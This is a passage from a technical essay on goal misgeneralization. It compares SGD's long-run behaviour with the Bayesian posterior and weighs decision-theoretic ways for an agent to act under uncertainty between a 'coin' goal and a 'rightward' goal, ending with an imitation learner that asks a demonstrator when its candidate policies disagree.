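where $b$ is the batch size. For a single weight this gives a variance of $\eta C/(2bH)$, while the posterior variance is $1/(nH)$. They are equal if $\eta=2b/(nC)$. With 10,000 examples, batches of 100 and $C=1$, the required learning rate is 0.02.

With several weights, one learning rate generally cannot match the posterior in every direction. If two directions have noise variances of 1.5 and 0.5, the best single rate gives 1.5 times the posterior variance in the first and half of it in the second. Mandt and colleagues prove that multiplying each gradient by a suitable multiple of the inverse of $C$ makes the match exact, but that matrix has a trillion entries for a network with a million weights. In their experiments on linear and logistic regression, constant-rate SGD came close to the posterior. They caution that their assumptions often fail early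 in training, before SGD has found a minimum, and that it is hard to say anything general about that phase.

The assumption of a quadratic bowl fails in networks because many directions in weight space have no curvature. The noise is also far from uniform. Guillaume Corlouer's forum post *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD* notes that experiments have found $C$ to be proportional to $H$ near such flat points. Putting $C=cH$ into the equation above gives $\Sigma=\frac{\eta c}{2b}I$, so SGD spreads equally far in every curved direction. The posterior instead spreads further in flatter directions. A direction with a hundredth of the curvature of another has 100 times the posterior variance.

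The noise in SGD vanishes in directions with no curvature. In the two-feature linear model, for example, it never changes $w_1-w_2$, even if the training outputs are noisy.

Langevin noise acts on the two weights separately, so it does change their difference. At $T=1$, the prediction on $(1,-1)$ eventually has variance 2, as in the posterior. But the prior's pull on this direction is weak, so the distribution needs on the order of $n/\eta$ steps to settle. With 10,000 examples and a learning rate of 0.1, that is roughly 100,000 steps, even though this model has no barriers to cross.

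### Noise strength and the choice between minima

Mandt and colleagues describe motion around one minimum. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* goes further and proposes that the noise from small batches drives training toward minima with high Bayesian evidence, or equivalently low free energy.

The paper measures the strength of the fluctuations by the noise scale, approximately $\eta n/b$. If the gradient noise had the same variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction, SGD would resemble Langevin dynamics with temperature $\varepsilon=\eta\sigma^2/(2b)$. The corresponding tempered posterior would have temperature $T=n\varepsilon$, which is the noise scale times $\sigma^2/2$. Doubling the learning rate or halving the batch size would double $T$.

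Experiments on a small digit classifier supported this scaling. Test accuracy was highest at an intermediate batch size, and the best size grew in proportion to the learning rate over two orders of magnitude. This is evidence that the noise scale matters, but any theory in which training depends mainly on $\eta n/b$ would predict the same relationship. The paper acknowledges that SGD noise is not uniform and changes with the weights. It relies on earlier experiments for the claim that this noise also moves training away from sharp minima.

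*What is the long-run distribution of stochastic gradient descent?* (Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues, 2024) shows why non-uniform noise matters for the choice between minima. On general losses with many minima, SGD run for long enough visits each group of critical points with a frequency that depends exponentially on an energy, with the step size as the temperature. It spends most of its time near the state of lowest energy. Because the energy depends on the statistics of the noise as well as the loss, this isn't always the state of lowest loss.

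In a one-dimensional example, valley A has loss 0, valley B has loss 0.01, and the ridge between them has loss 0.1. With uniform noise and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the density at the bottom of A is $e^{1}\approx2.7$ times that at the bottom of B. If the noise variance is instead four times as large throughout A's side, a run climbs out of A as if the valley were 0.025 deep rather than 0.1, while B's depth is still 0.09. Apart from smaller factors, the long-run odds become $e^{6.5}$, or about 670 to 1, in favor of B, although A fits the training data better. The posterior does not change, because it depends only on the loss and the prior.

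### Diffusion through a porous medium

In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) try to extend the comparison to networks whose minima are not quadratic. They start from how far the weights move. In ordinary Brownian motion, distance from the start grows as the square root of time, so going ten times as far takes 100 times as long. Late in training, a network's weights usually spread more slowly than this, as does water in soil, where narrow channels and dead ends slow it down.

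In this analogy, the low-loss weights are the pores. The learning coefficient $\lambda$ describes how much low-loss volume there is, and a second number, the spectral dimension $d_s$, describes how quickly SGD spreads through it. The distance travelled then grows as

$$R(t)\propto t^{\,d_s/(2\lambda)}$$

For a language model with 15 million weights, the estimates $\lambda=76.1$ and $d_s=48.3$ give an exponent of 0.32. This model would take roughly 1,300 times as long to go ten times as far.

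The power law closely fitted the movement of all six networks in the team's main comparison. But the team calculated $d_s$ from the measured distances and the estimated $\lambda$, so any value of $\lambda$ would have fitted equally well. Their prediction that $d_s$ never exceeds $\lambda$ is equivalent to an exponent of at most ½, so it only requires that the weights spread no faster than in Brownian motion. These tests support slow diffusion more than they support a particular role for $\lambda$.

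Within a region where the diffusion rate $D$ is roughly constant, the theory gives a steady state

$$p_s(w)\propto\exp\!\big(-\gamma L_n(w)/D\big)$$

where $L_n$ is the average training loss and $\gamma$ is the strength of the gradient's pull. Apart from the prior, this is a tempered posterior with $T=nD/\gamma$. Hennick and De Baerdemacker interpret the tempering as a correction for accessibility: SGD concentrates more than the posterior does because it cannot reach every good setting in practice.

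The correction depends on a length scale $\xi$, over which the theory averages the fine detail of the loss:

$$D=\xi^{\,2-2\lambda/d_s}$$

When $\lambda$ is 1.5 times $d_s$, $\xi=0.5$ gives $D=2$ and $\xi=2$ gives $D=0.5$. So whether a higher $\lambda$ speeds up or slows down diffusion depends on whether $\xi$ is below or above 1, and the theory does not determine $\xi$ in advance.

To test the steady state, they trained a small network from 500 random starts to separate two crescent-shaped groups of points, then sorted the solutions into clusters. SGD favored one cluster more than their approximate posterior did. After they applied the correction with $\xi=0.5$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions was 0.009, where 0 means identical.

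This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The team chose $\xi$ by checking which values made the theory match the distribution of SGD solutions. They also started the posterior sampler, SGLD, from the SGD solutions with the lowest loss and lowest $\lambda$. The chains were short, so they could easily have missed a region that SGD had not reached, even if it held a large share of the posterior.

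The steady state is also local, so it describes how a run moves around inside a region but not how likely the run was to enter it. Suppose the coin rule and the rightward rule occupy separate regions. The distribution over finished runs is then

$$q(w)=\pi_{\text{coin}}\,q_{\text{coin}}(w)+\pi_{\text{right}}\,q_{\text{right}}(w)$$

where $q_{\text{coin}}$ and $q_{\text{right}}$ are the distributions inside the two regions and the $\pi$'s are the shares of runs that end in each. The theorem can describe $q_{\text{coin}}$ and $q_{\text{right}}$ perfectly while the shares are 90/10 in training and 60/40 in the posterior. Hennick and De Baerdemacker suggest that their result explains the similar frequencies in the counting experiments, but those runs were probably too short to reach a steady state.

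Their derivation assumes large batches, a small learning rate and an approximate steady state, which they acknowledge may not exist. It also does not cover Adam, the optimizer used to train most large networks. Local sampling can still help researchers study a trained network. *From Global to Local* (2025) reports that stochastic-gradient samplers recovered information about the posterior around a solution in models with up to about 100 million weights, although no theorem guarantees that they sample the whole posterior.

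### How long a run stays in one well

A run has to cross a barrier to move between separate solutions. *An Eyring-Kramers Formula for Singular Wells* (Wang and Zhu, 2026) calculates how long this takes on average under Langevin dynamics. The loss in the paper has two wells, A and B, both with a minimum of zero. The lowest route between them goes over a single pass at height $h$.

At low temperature, the mean time to leave A is the mass of the well divided by the ease of crossing the pass. The mass is the integral of $\exp(-L/\varepsilon)$ over the well, which is proportional to $\varepsilon^{\lambda}$, apart from a possible logarithmic factor. The ease of crossing is proportional to $\varepsilon^{d/2}e^{-h/\varepsilon}$, where $d$ is the number of weights. Dividing and taking logarithms gives

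$$\log(\text{mean time})\approx\frac{h}{\varepsilon}+\Big(\lambda-\frac d2\Big)\log\varepsilon$$

plus a constant and a smaller term that depends on the multiplicity. If A is an ordinary quadratic minimum, $\lambda=d/2$ and the second term disappears, which leaves a classical formula from the theory of chemical reactions.

With $h=0.2$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the exponential factor is $e^{20}$, or about $5\times10^8$. One unit of time is $1/\eta$ steps, so at a learning rate of $\eta=0.1$ the factor corresponds to about 5 billion steps, leaving out the constant. Lowering $\lambda$ by 1 multiplies the time by $1/\varepsilon=100$. At this temperature, this change has the same effect as raising the barrier from 0.2 to about 0.246.

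A low $\lambda$ therefore gives a well more posterior mass and makes runs stay in it longer. The two effects go together because, in the long run, equally many runs must cross the pass in each direction. If one well has 100 times the mass of the other, each run in it must leave at a hundredth of the rate.

But neither fact determines which well a run enters first. Suppose the rightward rule's $\lambda$ is 1 lower than the coin rule's, so that it holds about 99% of the long-run distribution at $\varepsilon=0.01$. Suppose also that 70% of random starting points lead downhill to the coin rule, and that leaving its well takes 5 billion steps on average. After a million steps, about 70% of runs will still follow the coin rule. Such a barrier could explain why the toy model of superposition didn't move from the pentagon to the hexagon.

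Practitioners often lower the learning rate during training, which lowers the temperature. At $\varepsilon=0.05$, the exponential factor in the example is only $e^4\approx55$, so runs could often cross between the two wells. If the formula still held at that temperature, the odds between the wells would be about 20 to 1. As the temperature fell toward 0.01, crossings would become too rare for the odds to reach 100 to 1, so the final share of runs in each well would partly reflect an earlier, hotter stage of training.

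Wang and Zhu's proof assumes that the loss is analytic, which generally excludes ReLU networks, and that the weights wrap around like angles, so they cannot drift off indefinitely. It also assumes uniform noise, and the result holds only in the limit of low temperature. The theorem gives the mean crossing time, but Wang and Zhu note that finding the chance of a crossing within a fixed training budget requires more information. Two wells may also implement the same behavior, so matching a well to a rule requires a separate test.

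The proof also requires the pass to be an ordinary saddle, where the loss curves downward in one direction and upward in all the others. This assumption matters in large networks. For a well with a million weights and $\lambda=1{,}000$, the second term of the formula is about 2.3 million at $\varepsilon=0.01$, while $h/\varepsilon$ is only 20. But in a real network, many directions would probably be flat at the pass as well as in the well, which would make crossing easier and could cancel most of the second term. Wang and Zhu leave flat passes and multiple routes to future work.

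### Moving without crossing a barrier

Solutions can also be connected by a path along which the training loss stays at its minimum. The line of perfect fits in the two-feature model is one such path, and its points disagree on unfamiliar inputs. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (Larsson, 2026) studies how low-temperature Langevin noise moves a run along such a set of solutions. The analysis indicates that the run drifts toward points with a lower $\lambda$.

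For example, the loss $L(a,b)=a^4b^2$ is zero on both axes. Away from the crossing, $\lambda$ is $\tfrac12$ on the line $b=0$ and $\tfrac14$ on the line $a=0$. A run that starts on $b=0$ is in a valley whose width is proportional to $1/a^2$, so the valley widens toward the crossing. Random kicks across the valley tend to push the run toward the wide part, with an average pull that grows as $2/|a|$. The run reaches the crossing, moves onto the line $a=0$ and stays there. If the loss is $a^2b^2$ instead, the run stops at the crossing.

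This takes far less time than crossing a barrier, because the time needed grows in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$ as the temperature falls, rather than exponentially. The drift could therefore affect training even where runs never move between separate wells. However, Larsson's result only identifies a candidate for the limiting motion on each part of the zero-loss set. It does not prove that the actual process converges to this candidate, or rigorously join the parts together. It also requires an analytic loss and uniform noise.

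Li, Wang and Arora allow more realistic noise in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (2021). They derive how SGD moves along a smooth set of minima, which depends on both the covariance of the noise and the shape of the loss. The motion becomes visible after a number of steps proportional to $1/\eta^2$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, so halving $\eta$ quadruples the number of steps. Larsson explains that this theory rigorously establishes a bias toward flatter minima.

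However, that bias is not a preference for low $\lambda$. The theory assumes that the loss curves upward in every direction leaving the set, which makes $\lambda$ the same at every point of a connected set. This assumption excludes crossings like the one in $a^4b^2$, where $\lambda$ changes, so theorems about general noise and theorems about changes in $\lambda$ cover different cases.

Corlouer's simulations suggest what can happen when both complications are present. Each model has one or two weights $w$, multiplies its input by a polynomial $p(w)$, and is trained on noisy outputs. The output noise affects the weights in proportion to the slope of $p$. With a single weight $a$ and $p(a)=a$, the slope is 1 at the minimum $a=0$, so SGD keeps moving. If $p(a)=a^2$, the slope at the minimum is $2a=0$, so the gradient and its noise are both zero.

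In one simulation, the minima formed a line with a single flatter point on it, and the loss curved upward on either side of the line. Noise pushed runs off the line, and the gradient moved them in a zigzag toward the flatter point, consistent with the posterior. When Corlouer made the line flat in both directions, the runs stopped wherever they approached it, although no barrier separated them from the flattest point. As the number of examples grew, the posterior concentrated around that point, but the SGD runs remained spread along the line.

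Runs also failed to cross between two one-dimensional minima of different flatness, but they readily left a minimum when its sharpness and the learning rate were both high enough. Sharpness affected these escapes more than barrier height did, because a sharper minimum produces more noise. Langevin dynamics with fixed uniform noise lacks this effect. The models are tiny, and Corlouer cautions that large language models usually stop training before they reach a minimum.

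Ganguli's *A strong implicit bias in SGD dynamics towards much simpler subnetworks* describes invariant sets, regions of weight space that SGD cannot leave after entering. For example, if all the weights into and out of a ReLU neuron are zero, every batch gives them a gradient of zero, so the neuron remains unused. Langevin noise would immediately make those weights nonzero. Under certain conditions, the noise in SGD draws the weights toward invariant sets and leaves a simpler network. SGD can therefore end training in such a set, even though the set has no volume and so has zero posterior probability under a smooth prior.

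## Decision-theoretic arguments: ways to act on a mixture over goals

Even if the weights of 0.6 on the coin rule and 0.4 on the rightward rule are correct, the agent still needs a way to turn them into actions. Different ways lead to different behavior in the same level.

Suppose the agent is in the middle of a flat corridor, with the coin ten squares to the left and the end of the level ten squares to the right. Touching either one ends the level. We can treat each rule as the pursuit of a goal with a utility, a number that measures how good an outcome is by that goal. The coin goal's utility is 1 if the agent reaches the coin and 0 otherwise, and the rightward goal's utility is 1 if the agent reaches the end of the level and 0 otherwise.

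### Averaging the utilities

The agent can weight each goal's utility by the goal's probability and choose the action $a$ with the highest total:

$$V(a)=0.6\,U_{\text{coin}}(a)+0.4\,U_{\text{right}}(a)$$

Going left scores 0.6 and going right scores 0.4, so the agent always goes left. The weighted average is itself a utility function, so an agent that maximizes it is coherent in the sense that all its choices follow one fixed ranking of outcomes.

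If we add a door leading to a second room, where the coin lies against the end wall as it did in training, the agent can satisfy both goals there. The door jams one time in ten, so trying it has an expected utility of 0.9 under each goal, and the average is also 0.9. This is higher than the average for walking left or right, so the agent tries the door. An agent with only the coin goal would walk left for a certain utility of 1, and an agent with only the rightward goal would walk right.

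A theorem from economics supports this way of combining goals. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, argued that a society's welfare is a weighted sum of its members' utilities. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states the theorem with three conditions. The first two are that each individual's ranking of lotteries over outcomes obeys expected utility theory, and that the overall ranking does too. The third is that if every individual ranks one lottery at least as high as another, so does the overall ranking, and it ranks that lottery strictly higher if at least one individual does. Any overall ranking that meets these conditions is equivalent to ranking by the sum of the individuals' utilities, on suitably chosen scales.

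We can treat candidate goals as the individuals. Drawing one goal at random and following it violates the third condition when the door is available, because the draw gives the coin goal an expected utility of 0.6 and the rightward goal 0.4, while the door gives each 0.9.

Greaves notes that critics such as Peter Diamond have questioned the condition that an overall ranking should obey expected utility theory, partly on grounds of fairness. If both goals had probability 0.5 and there were no door, an expected utility maximizer would be indifferent between going left, going right and tossing a coin, although only the toss gives both goals a chance. Fairness may matter between people, but whether it also matters between hypotheses about one agent's goal is a separate question.

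### The scale problem

Multiplying a utility function by a positive number doesn't change which actions maximize it. An agent with the utility $2U_{\text{right}}$ behaves like one with $U_{\text{right}}$, in training and everywhere else. But if we double the rightward utility in the average, going right scores 0.8 and going left still scores 0.6, so the combined agent switches from going left to going right. Any factor above 1.5 causes this switch.

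We cannot determine the right factor from training behavior, which is the same for every factor, or from Harsanyi's theorem. As Greaves explains, expected utility theory does not fix the scale or zero point of each utility function, and a sum that matches the overall ranking on one choice of scales generally fails to match it on another. Someone has to supply the overall ranking or the scales.

The size of the training reward could set a common scale for the two utilities. If the game gave 10 points for each finished level, and the two goals are rival hypotheses about what earned the points, both utilities should equal 10 on a finished training level. This works for an agent that represents its hypotheses as predictions of reward, but not for a posterior over policies, which contains no such predictions.

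Philosophers face the same difficulty when they ask how to act under uncertainty about which moral theory is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* calls it the problem of intertheoretic comparisons. Someone might be undecided between utilitarianism, which favors killing one person to save five, and a theory that forbids killing the innocent. To average the two, this person has to know whether four extra deaths are worse according to utilitarianism than killing an innocent person is according to the other theory. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) defend averaging where such comparisons are possible, and call it maximizing expected choiceworthiness.

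The simplest way to avoid comparisons is to follow the most probable theory and ignore the rest. In the corridor, the agent would then always go left and never try the door. This method also depends on how we count theories. If the coin rule's probability of 0.6 splits evenly between "touch the coin" and "touch anything round and yellow", each version has 0.3, and the rightward rule becomes the most probable at 0.4. The agent then goes right, although it would go left under either version of the coin rule.

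Other proposals set the scales by a formula. The encyclopedia describes one by Ted Lockhart, who treats the gap between the best and worst available options as equally large for every theory. Because the options change from one choice to the next, the exchange rate between theories changes too, and an agent can lose by every theory's measure. To see how, let the agent face two offers:

- The first would gain the coin goal 1 unit and cost the rightward goal 2. After rescaling, accepting scores $0.6-0.4=0.2$, so the agent accepts.
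- The second would cost the coin goal 2 units and gain the rightward goal 1. A third option, which would cost the coin goal 10 and do nothing for the rightward goal, is also available. It stretches the coin goal's range to 10, so accepting the offer scores $-0.6\times0.2+0.4=0.28$, and the agent accepts again.

Each goal is now 1 unit worse off than if the agent had refused both offers.

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord proposed equalizing the variance of each theory's values over all possible options instead. This keeps the exchange rate constant, but the result depends on how much weight each option gets in the variance. Suppose half of all options, by weight, reach the coin and a tenth reach the end, so the standard deviations of the two utilities are 0.5 and 0.3. Equalizing them multiplies the rightward utility by 5/3 relative to the coin utility, so going right scores 0.67 and beats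 going left. Going left would win if both kinds of outcome had equal weight.

Averaging can also let an improbable goal determine the choice, a problem known as fanaticism. A third goal with probability 0.001 would outweigh the coin goal if its utility scale were more than 600 times as large.

### Bargaining between goals

Bostrom (2009), in *Moral uncertainty*, proposed a different compromise, developed with Toby Ord. Each moral theory is given delegates in an imaginary parliament in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain and vote as if each option's chance of winning equaled its share of the votes, which gives a majority a reason to make concessions. In fact, the option with the most votes always wins, so the agent doesn't randomize, but the delegates don't know this.

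In the corridor, 60 delegates represent the coin goal and 40 represent the rightward goal. Without a deal, the first group expects a utility of 0.6 and the second 0.4. Both groups therefore gain from any option worth more than 0.6 by the coin goal and more than 0.4 by the rightward goal, such as one worth 0.65 and 0.45. That option's weighted average is 0.57, compared with 0.6 for going left, so an agent that averaged the utilities would go left. The delegates' agreement doesn't depend on how each goal's utility is scaled, because each group compares the option only with its own expected utility.

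In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) see this ability to find compromises as an advantage over averaging, which they say tends to recommend options that are extreme according to one theory or another. They also argue that a parliament resists fanaticism, because a theory gets no extra delegates for implying that more is at stake.

Delegates can still trade votes based on what matters most under their own theory. For example, an agent might face two levels in which it must serve one goal or the other. In the first level, success is worth 1 unit under the coin goal and 10 under the rightward goal, and in the second these values are reversed. Separate lotteries would give an expected 6.6 units under the coin goal and 4.4 under the rightward goal. If each group of delegates concedes the level it cares less about, the result is 10 units under each goal.

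The delegates can make this trade only if they consider both levels together. Newberry and Ord acknowledge that voting on each decision separately can produce a sequence of decisions that is worse than some other sequence according to every theory, and that a single vote on all future decisions would be too complex to carry out. Majority preferences can also form a cycle. With three equally probable theories, two thirds of the delegates may favor A over B, two thirds B over C, and two thirds C over A. Bostrom describes the parliament as a metaphor that leaves many details open, and someone would still have to build the bargaining procedure for a trained network.

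### Drawing one goal and keeping it

An agent can avoid both comparisons and bargaining by choosing one goal at random and pursuing it until the level ends. It walks straight to the coin with probability 0.6 and straight to the end of the level with probability 0.4. Each run is coherent because the agent follows one utility function throughout, but nobody can tell before a run starts which goal it will pursue.

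This procedure has an averaged utility of $0.6\times0.6+0.4\times0.4=0.52$ on the original scales, compared with 0.6 for always going left. The agent also never tries the door, because it has another option that is certain to achieve whichever goal it has drawn.

This procedure is closely related to Thompson sampling, also called posterior sampling, in which an agent draws one hypothesis from its posterior and acts as if it were true. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Thompson introduced the idea in 1933 for what are now called bandit problems, in which a player repeatedly chooses between slot machines with unknown payout rates. For problems that unfold over many steps, Strens suggested in 2000 that the agent keep each hypothesis for a whole episode, or for about as many steps as it needs to plan ahead, while Ortega and Braun suggested in 2010 that it draw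 a new one at every step.

The usual reason for drawing at random is to learn. Each draw leads the agent to test a hypothesis, and the results improve the posterior. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) explains that the agent explores less often as it settles on the best action. A CoinRun agent that receives no rewards after training learns nothing from its draws, so its weights stay at 0.6 and 0.4.

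### Drawing again at every step

If the agent draws a new goal at every step, it moves left with probability 0.6 and right with probability 0.4. It moves left by an average of $0.6-0.4=0.2$ squares per step, so it needs about 50 steps to reach the coin ten squares away. It gets there without ever moving right in 0.6% of runs.

Redrawing also changes where the agent ends up. Steps to the left mostly cancel the occasional steps to the right, so the agent nearly always reaches the more probable goal. The table shows what happens if the agent keeps each draw for a fixed number of steps.

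| Steps per draw | Runs that reach the coin | Average length of a run |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 60.0% | 10 steps |
| 5 | 69.2% | 19 steps |
| 2 | 88.4% | 38 steps |
| 1 | 98.3% | 48 steps |

The last average is slightly below 50 because a few runs reach the end of the level instead. If time matters at all, drawing at every step is wasteful under both goals, because a single draw with odds of 98.3 to 1.7 would give the same chances of success in ten steps.

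*Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (Osband, Blundell and colleagues, 2016) compared these ways of sampling on a chain of $N$ states. The agent had to find a large reward at the far end, with a small reward near the start, and each episode lasted $N+9$ steps. A network with several output branches, each giving its own estimates of future reward, served as a rough posterior. One version of the agent picked a branch at the start of each episode and followed it throughout. A second picked a new branch at every step, and a third combined the branches into one policy.

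Only the agent that kept its branch for the whole episode kept learning efficiently as the chain grew. For agents that don't explore over several steps, the team gives a lower bound of $99+2^{N-11}$ episodes on the expected learning time. That is 611 episodes for a chain of 20 states and more than 500,000 for a chain of 30. The agents in this experiment had a single goal, earning the reward, and were uncertain about where it was. The difficulty is still the same as in the corridor, because an agent that keeps changing its plan rarely gets far from where it started.

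### What an average over networks does

For policy networks, the Bayesian model average combines the probabilities that the networks assign to each action. It doesn't use utilities, so the scale problem doesn't arise. But if every network in the posterior gives the door probability zero, so does the average, even though the door is a compromise worth 0.9 under either goal. To find the door by averaging, an agent would first have to recover utilities from the networks and choose scales for them.

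Averaging works differently for networks that estimate future reward, like the branches in Osband and colleagues' experiment. An agent can average their estimates for each action and pick the action with the highest average. This is a form of utility averaging that uses the training reward as the common scale.

The average over policy networks conditions only on the training data. If the agent uses it unchanged at every step, the weights stay at 0.6 and 0.4 throughout the level. This is equivalent to drawing a new goal at each step, so the agent drifts. An agent that also updated the weights on its earlier actions in the level would behave very differently.

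### Treating past actions as evidence

Suppose that each policy follows its goal only 80% of the time, so the coin policy steps left with probability 0.8 and the rightward policy with probability 0.2. The average gives the first step left a probability of $0.6\times0.8+0.4\times0.2=0.56$. If the agent does step left, Bayes' rule raises the coin policy's weight to

$$\frac{0.6\times0.8}{0.6\times0.8+0.4\times0.2}\approx0.86$$

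The agent then steps left with probability 0.71. The coin policy's weight is 0.96 after two leftward steps and 0.99 after three. An early step to the right would instead lower the weight from 0.6 to 0.27. The agent soon behaves as if it had committed to one goal, although it never explicitly sampled one.

It behaves exactly like an agent that did. Let $g$ stand for a goal with probability $p(g)$, and let $\pi_g(a\mid s)$ be the probability that its policy gives to action $a$ in situation $s$. If the agent draws one goal and keeps it, the probability of the actions $a_1,\dots,a_T$ in the situations $s_1,\dots,s_T$ is

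$$\sum_g p(g)\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi_g(a_t\mid s_t)$$

The chain rule of probability splits this into a product of one factor per step:

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\sum_g p(g\mid a_1,\dots,a_{t-1})\,\pi_g(a_t\mid s_t)\Big]$$

Each factor is the average over policies, with weights updated on the earlier actions. Any given sequence of actions is therefore equally likely under both procedures. Random events in the level don't affect this, provided they depend only on what the agent does and not on its goal. In 60% of long runs the weight on the coin policy approaches 1, and in the other 40% it approaches 0.

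The two procedures also match in speed. An agent that has settled on the coin policy drifts left by 0.6 squares per step and needs about 17 steps to cover ten squares. If the weights were held at 0.6 and 0.4, these noisier policies would produce a drift of only 0.12 squares per step, and the agent would need about 83 steps.

### Why an agent's own actions can mislead it

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) argues that an agent should not treat its own actions as evidence about hidden facts. In the paper's smallest example, a prize is equally likely to be in either of two boxes, and the other box contains a frog. A model learns from an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. When the model only watches, the expert's choice reveals where the prize is.

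The model then has to choose a box itself. It has no information about where the prize is, so it picks one at random. If it treats this choice as evidence, as it did the expert's, it assigns probability one to the prize being in the box it picked, when the correct probability is still one half. The team calls this error a self-delusion.

Their solution is to treat the agent's actions as interventions, a term from causal reasoning for values that someone sets from outside. An intervention, written $\mathrm{do}(a)$, tells us nothing about the usual causes of the action. For a hidden fact $\theta$, an action $a$ and an observation $o$, the two ways of updating are

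$$p(\theta\mid a,o)\propto p(\theta)\,p(a\mid\theta)\,p(o\mid\theta,a)$$

$$p(\theta\mid\mathrm{do}(a),o)\propto p(\theta)\,p(o\mid\theta,a)$$

The second formula leaves out $p(a\mid\theta)$, so the agent learns from the results of its actions but not from having chosen them.

They demonstrate the difference in a bandit problem with five slot machines, called arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert plays the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. They ran a model of this expert three times with each kind of update, for 20 rounds per run, without giving it the identity of the best arm. When the model's own choices were treated as evidence, it settled on a wrong arm in two of the three runs. When they were treated as interventions, it explored more and was mostly playing the best arm by the end of all three.

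The formulas show why the model had such trouble abandoning wrong arms. The model treats its choice of an arm as evidence that the arm is better than any given alternative, which multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.1, or 6. A round without a payout multiplies them by 0.25/0.75, or 1/3. Even a failed round therefore doubles the odds in favor of the chosen arm. If the update ignores the action, the same round divides the odds by 3.

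Whether the coin agent's actions are evidence depends on what its weights of 0.6 and 0.4 describe. If they describe which policy the agent has drawn, someone who watches three leftward steps can conclude that the rest of the run will probably follow the coin policy. If they describe what the designers wanted, the same three steps contain no information, because the agent took them without asking anyone. An agent that updated on them would become 99% sure that the designers wanted the coin, and in another run it could become just as sure that they did not.

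An agent that doesn't count its own actions as evidence still needs a rule for choosing them. Ortega and colleagues point out that sampling an action from the weighted average of the policies is the same as drawing a hypothesis and then sampling an action from its policy. In a corridor where the agent observes nothing new, the weights stay at 0.6 and 0.4, and an agent that draws again at every step keeps switching between goals. But it can instead draw once, store the goal as a plan and follow it. If it draws the more likely goal, it can pursue that goal while still believing that the other has a 40% chance of being the intended one. The objection is therefore to the agent mistakenly treating its own actions as evidence about the intended goal, and not to its keeping one goal.

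A network that predicts the next action from everything before it may not separate its plan from its beliefs in this way. Ortega and colleagues show how to train one to treat its own actions as interventions. After the network acts, an expert who knows the hidden fact reveals what they would have done instead. Training then raises the probability of the expert's action. Recordings of experts are generally not enough, because once the network departs from the recorded action, the recording doesn't show what the expert would have done next. The problem matters less when observations quickly reveal the hidden fact. Language models face a version of it whenever they continue their own text.

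### Failing to anticipate later choices

An agent can also misjudge an action by wrongly assuming what it will do afterwards. In *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models*, Karwowski and Douglas (2026) study this error in models that learn how people or programs act and then choose actions by conditioning on success. At every step, these models estimate which action would probably come next in a successful sequence.

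In their example, a racer chooses between a ridge and a forest, and each path forks once more. On the ridge, one branch leads quickly to the finish, which counts as a certain success, and the other ends in a chasm. In the forest, both branches lead to the finish more slowly, which counts as a success with probability 3/4. The model starts with equal probabilities for every choice. Random play succeeds half the time on the ridge and three quarters of the time in the forest, so conditioning on success gives the ridge a probability of

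$$\frac{1/2}{1/2+3/4}=0.4$$

But at the second fork on the ridge, the model would condition on success again and take the safe branch every time. Taking the ridge would therefore always succeed, and the model avoids it only because it predicts that it will play randomly later. Karwowski and Douglas call this mismatch incoherence. The model already predicts the original data correctly, so better predictions of those data would not remove the incoherence.

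Retraining the model on its own actions does remove it. After one round, the model predicts that it will take the safe branch, and conditioning on success again raises the probability of the ridge from 0.4 to 0.47. Another round raises it to 0.54, and further rounds move it toward 1. Karwowski and Douglas prove that expected reward never falls from one round to the next, and that the process approaches an optimal policy if the starting model gives every action some probability. When actions have predictable results, retraining is equivalent to lowering a temperature, which makes the policy favor successful actions more strongly.

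They also tested the measure on 140 small, randomly generated decision problems. Incoherence was higher where the best action if later actions are random differed more often from the optimal action, with a correlation of 0.40. Over four rounds of retraining, reward and coherence rose together, with an average correlation of 0.98. The largest problem had 122 states, and they did not test neural networks.

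A coin agent that draws a new goal at every step makes the opposite mistake to the racer, which underestimates its later choices. The coin policy overestimates its control over later steps. Suppose that a shortcut to the coin crosses a bridge, and the agent falls unless it takes three leftward steps in a row. The coin policy steps onto the bridge because it would keep going left. But it controls each of the next two steps only 60% of the time, so the agent gets across with probability 0.36.

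Retraining requires a definition of success, so it would not settle how to act on a mixture over goals. It produces an agent that goes left if success means reaching the coin, and one that goes right if success means reaching the end. An agent that draws one goal from the mixture and keeps it crosses the bridge safely without retraining, because the same policy takes all three steps.

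## Guarantees and tests for agents that stay uncertain about the goal

An agent that averages its candidate goals, or draws one and keeps it, never asks anyone which goal its designers intended. It could instead keep several candidates and ask a person whenever those goals would lead to different actions. Under strong assumptions, this provably keeps accidents unlikely for one kind of learner.

### An imitator that asks when its models disagree

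Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed a learner that copies a demonstrator, the person or program whose behavior it should reproduce. Its hypotheses are policies that the demonstrator might be following. At each step, the learner does the following:

1. It calculates the posterior weight of each policy, using only the actions that the demonstrator chose. Its own actions don't count as evidence, so it avoids the self-delusion that Ortega and colleagues describe.
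2. It ranks the policies by weight and keeps the leading ones. A policy stays in this group if its weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of itself and all the policies ranked above it.
3. For each action, it takes the lowest probability that any leading policy gives to that action.
4. It takes each action with that lowest probability. If the policies disagree, these probabilities add up to less than one, and the learner uses the remainder to ask the demonstrator to choose.

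If $\Pi^\alpha$ is the leading group and $h$ is everything that has happened so far, the probability of asking is

$$\theta(h)=1-\sum_a\min_{\pi\in\Pi^\alpha}\pi(a\mid h)$$

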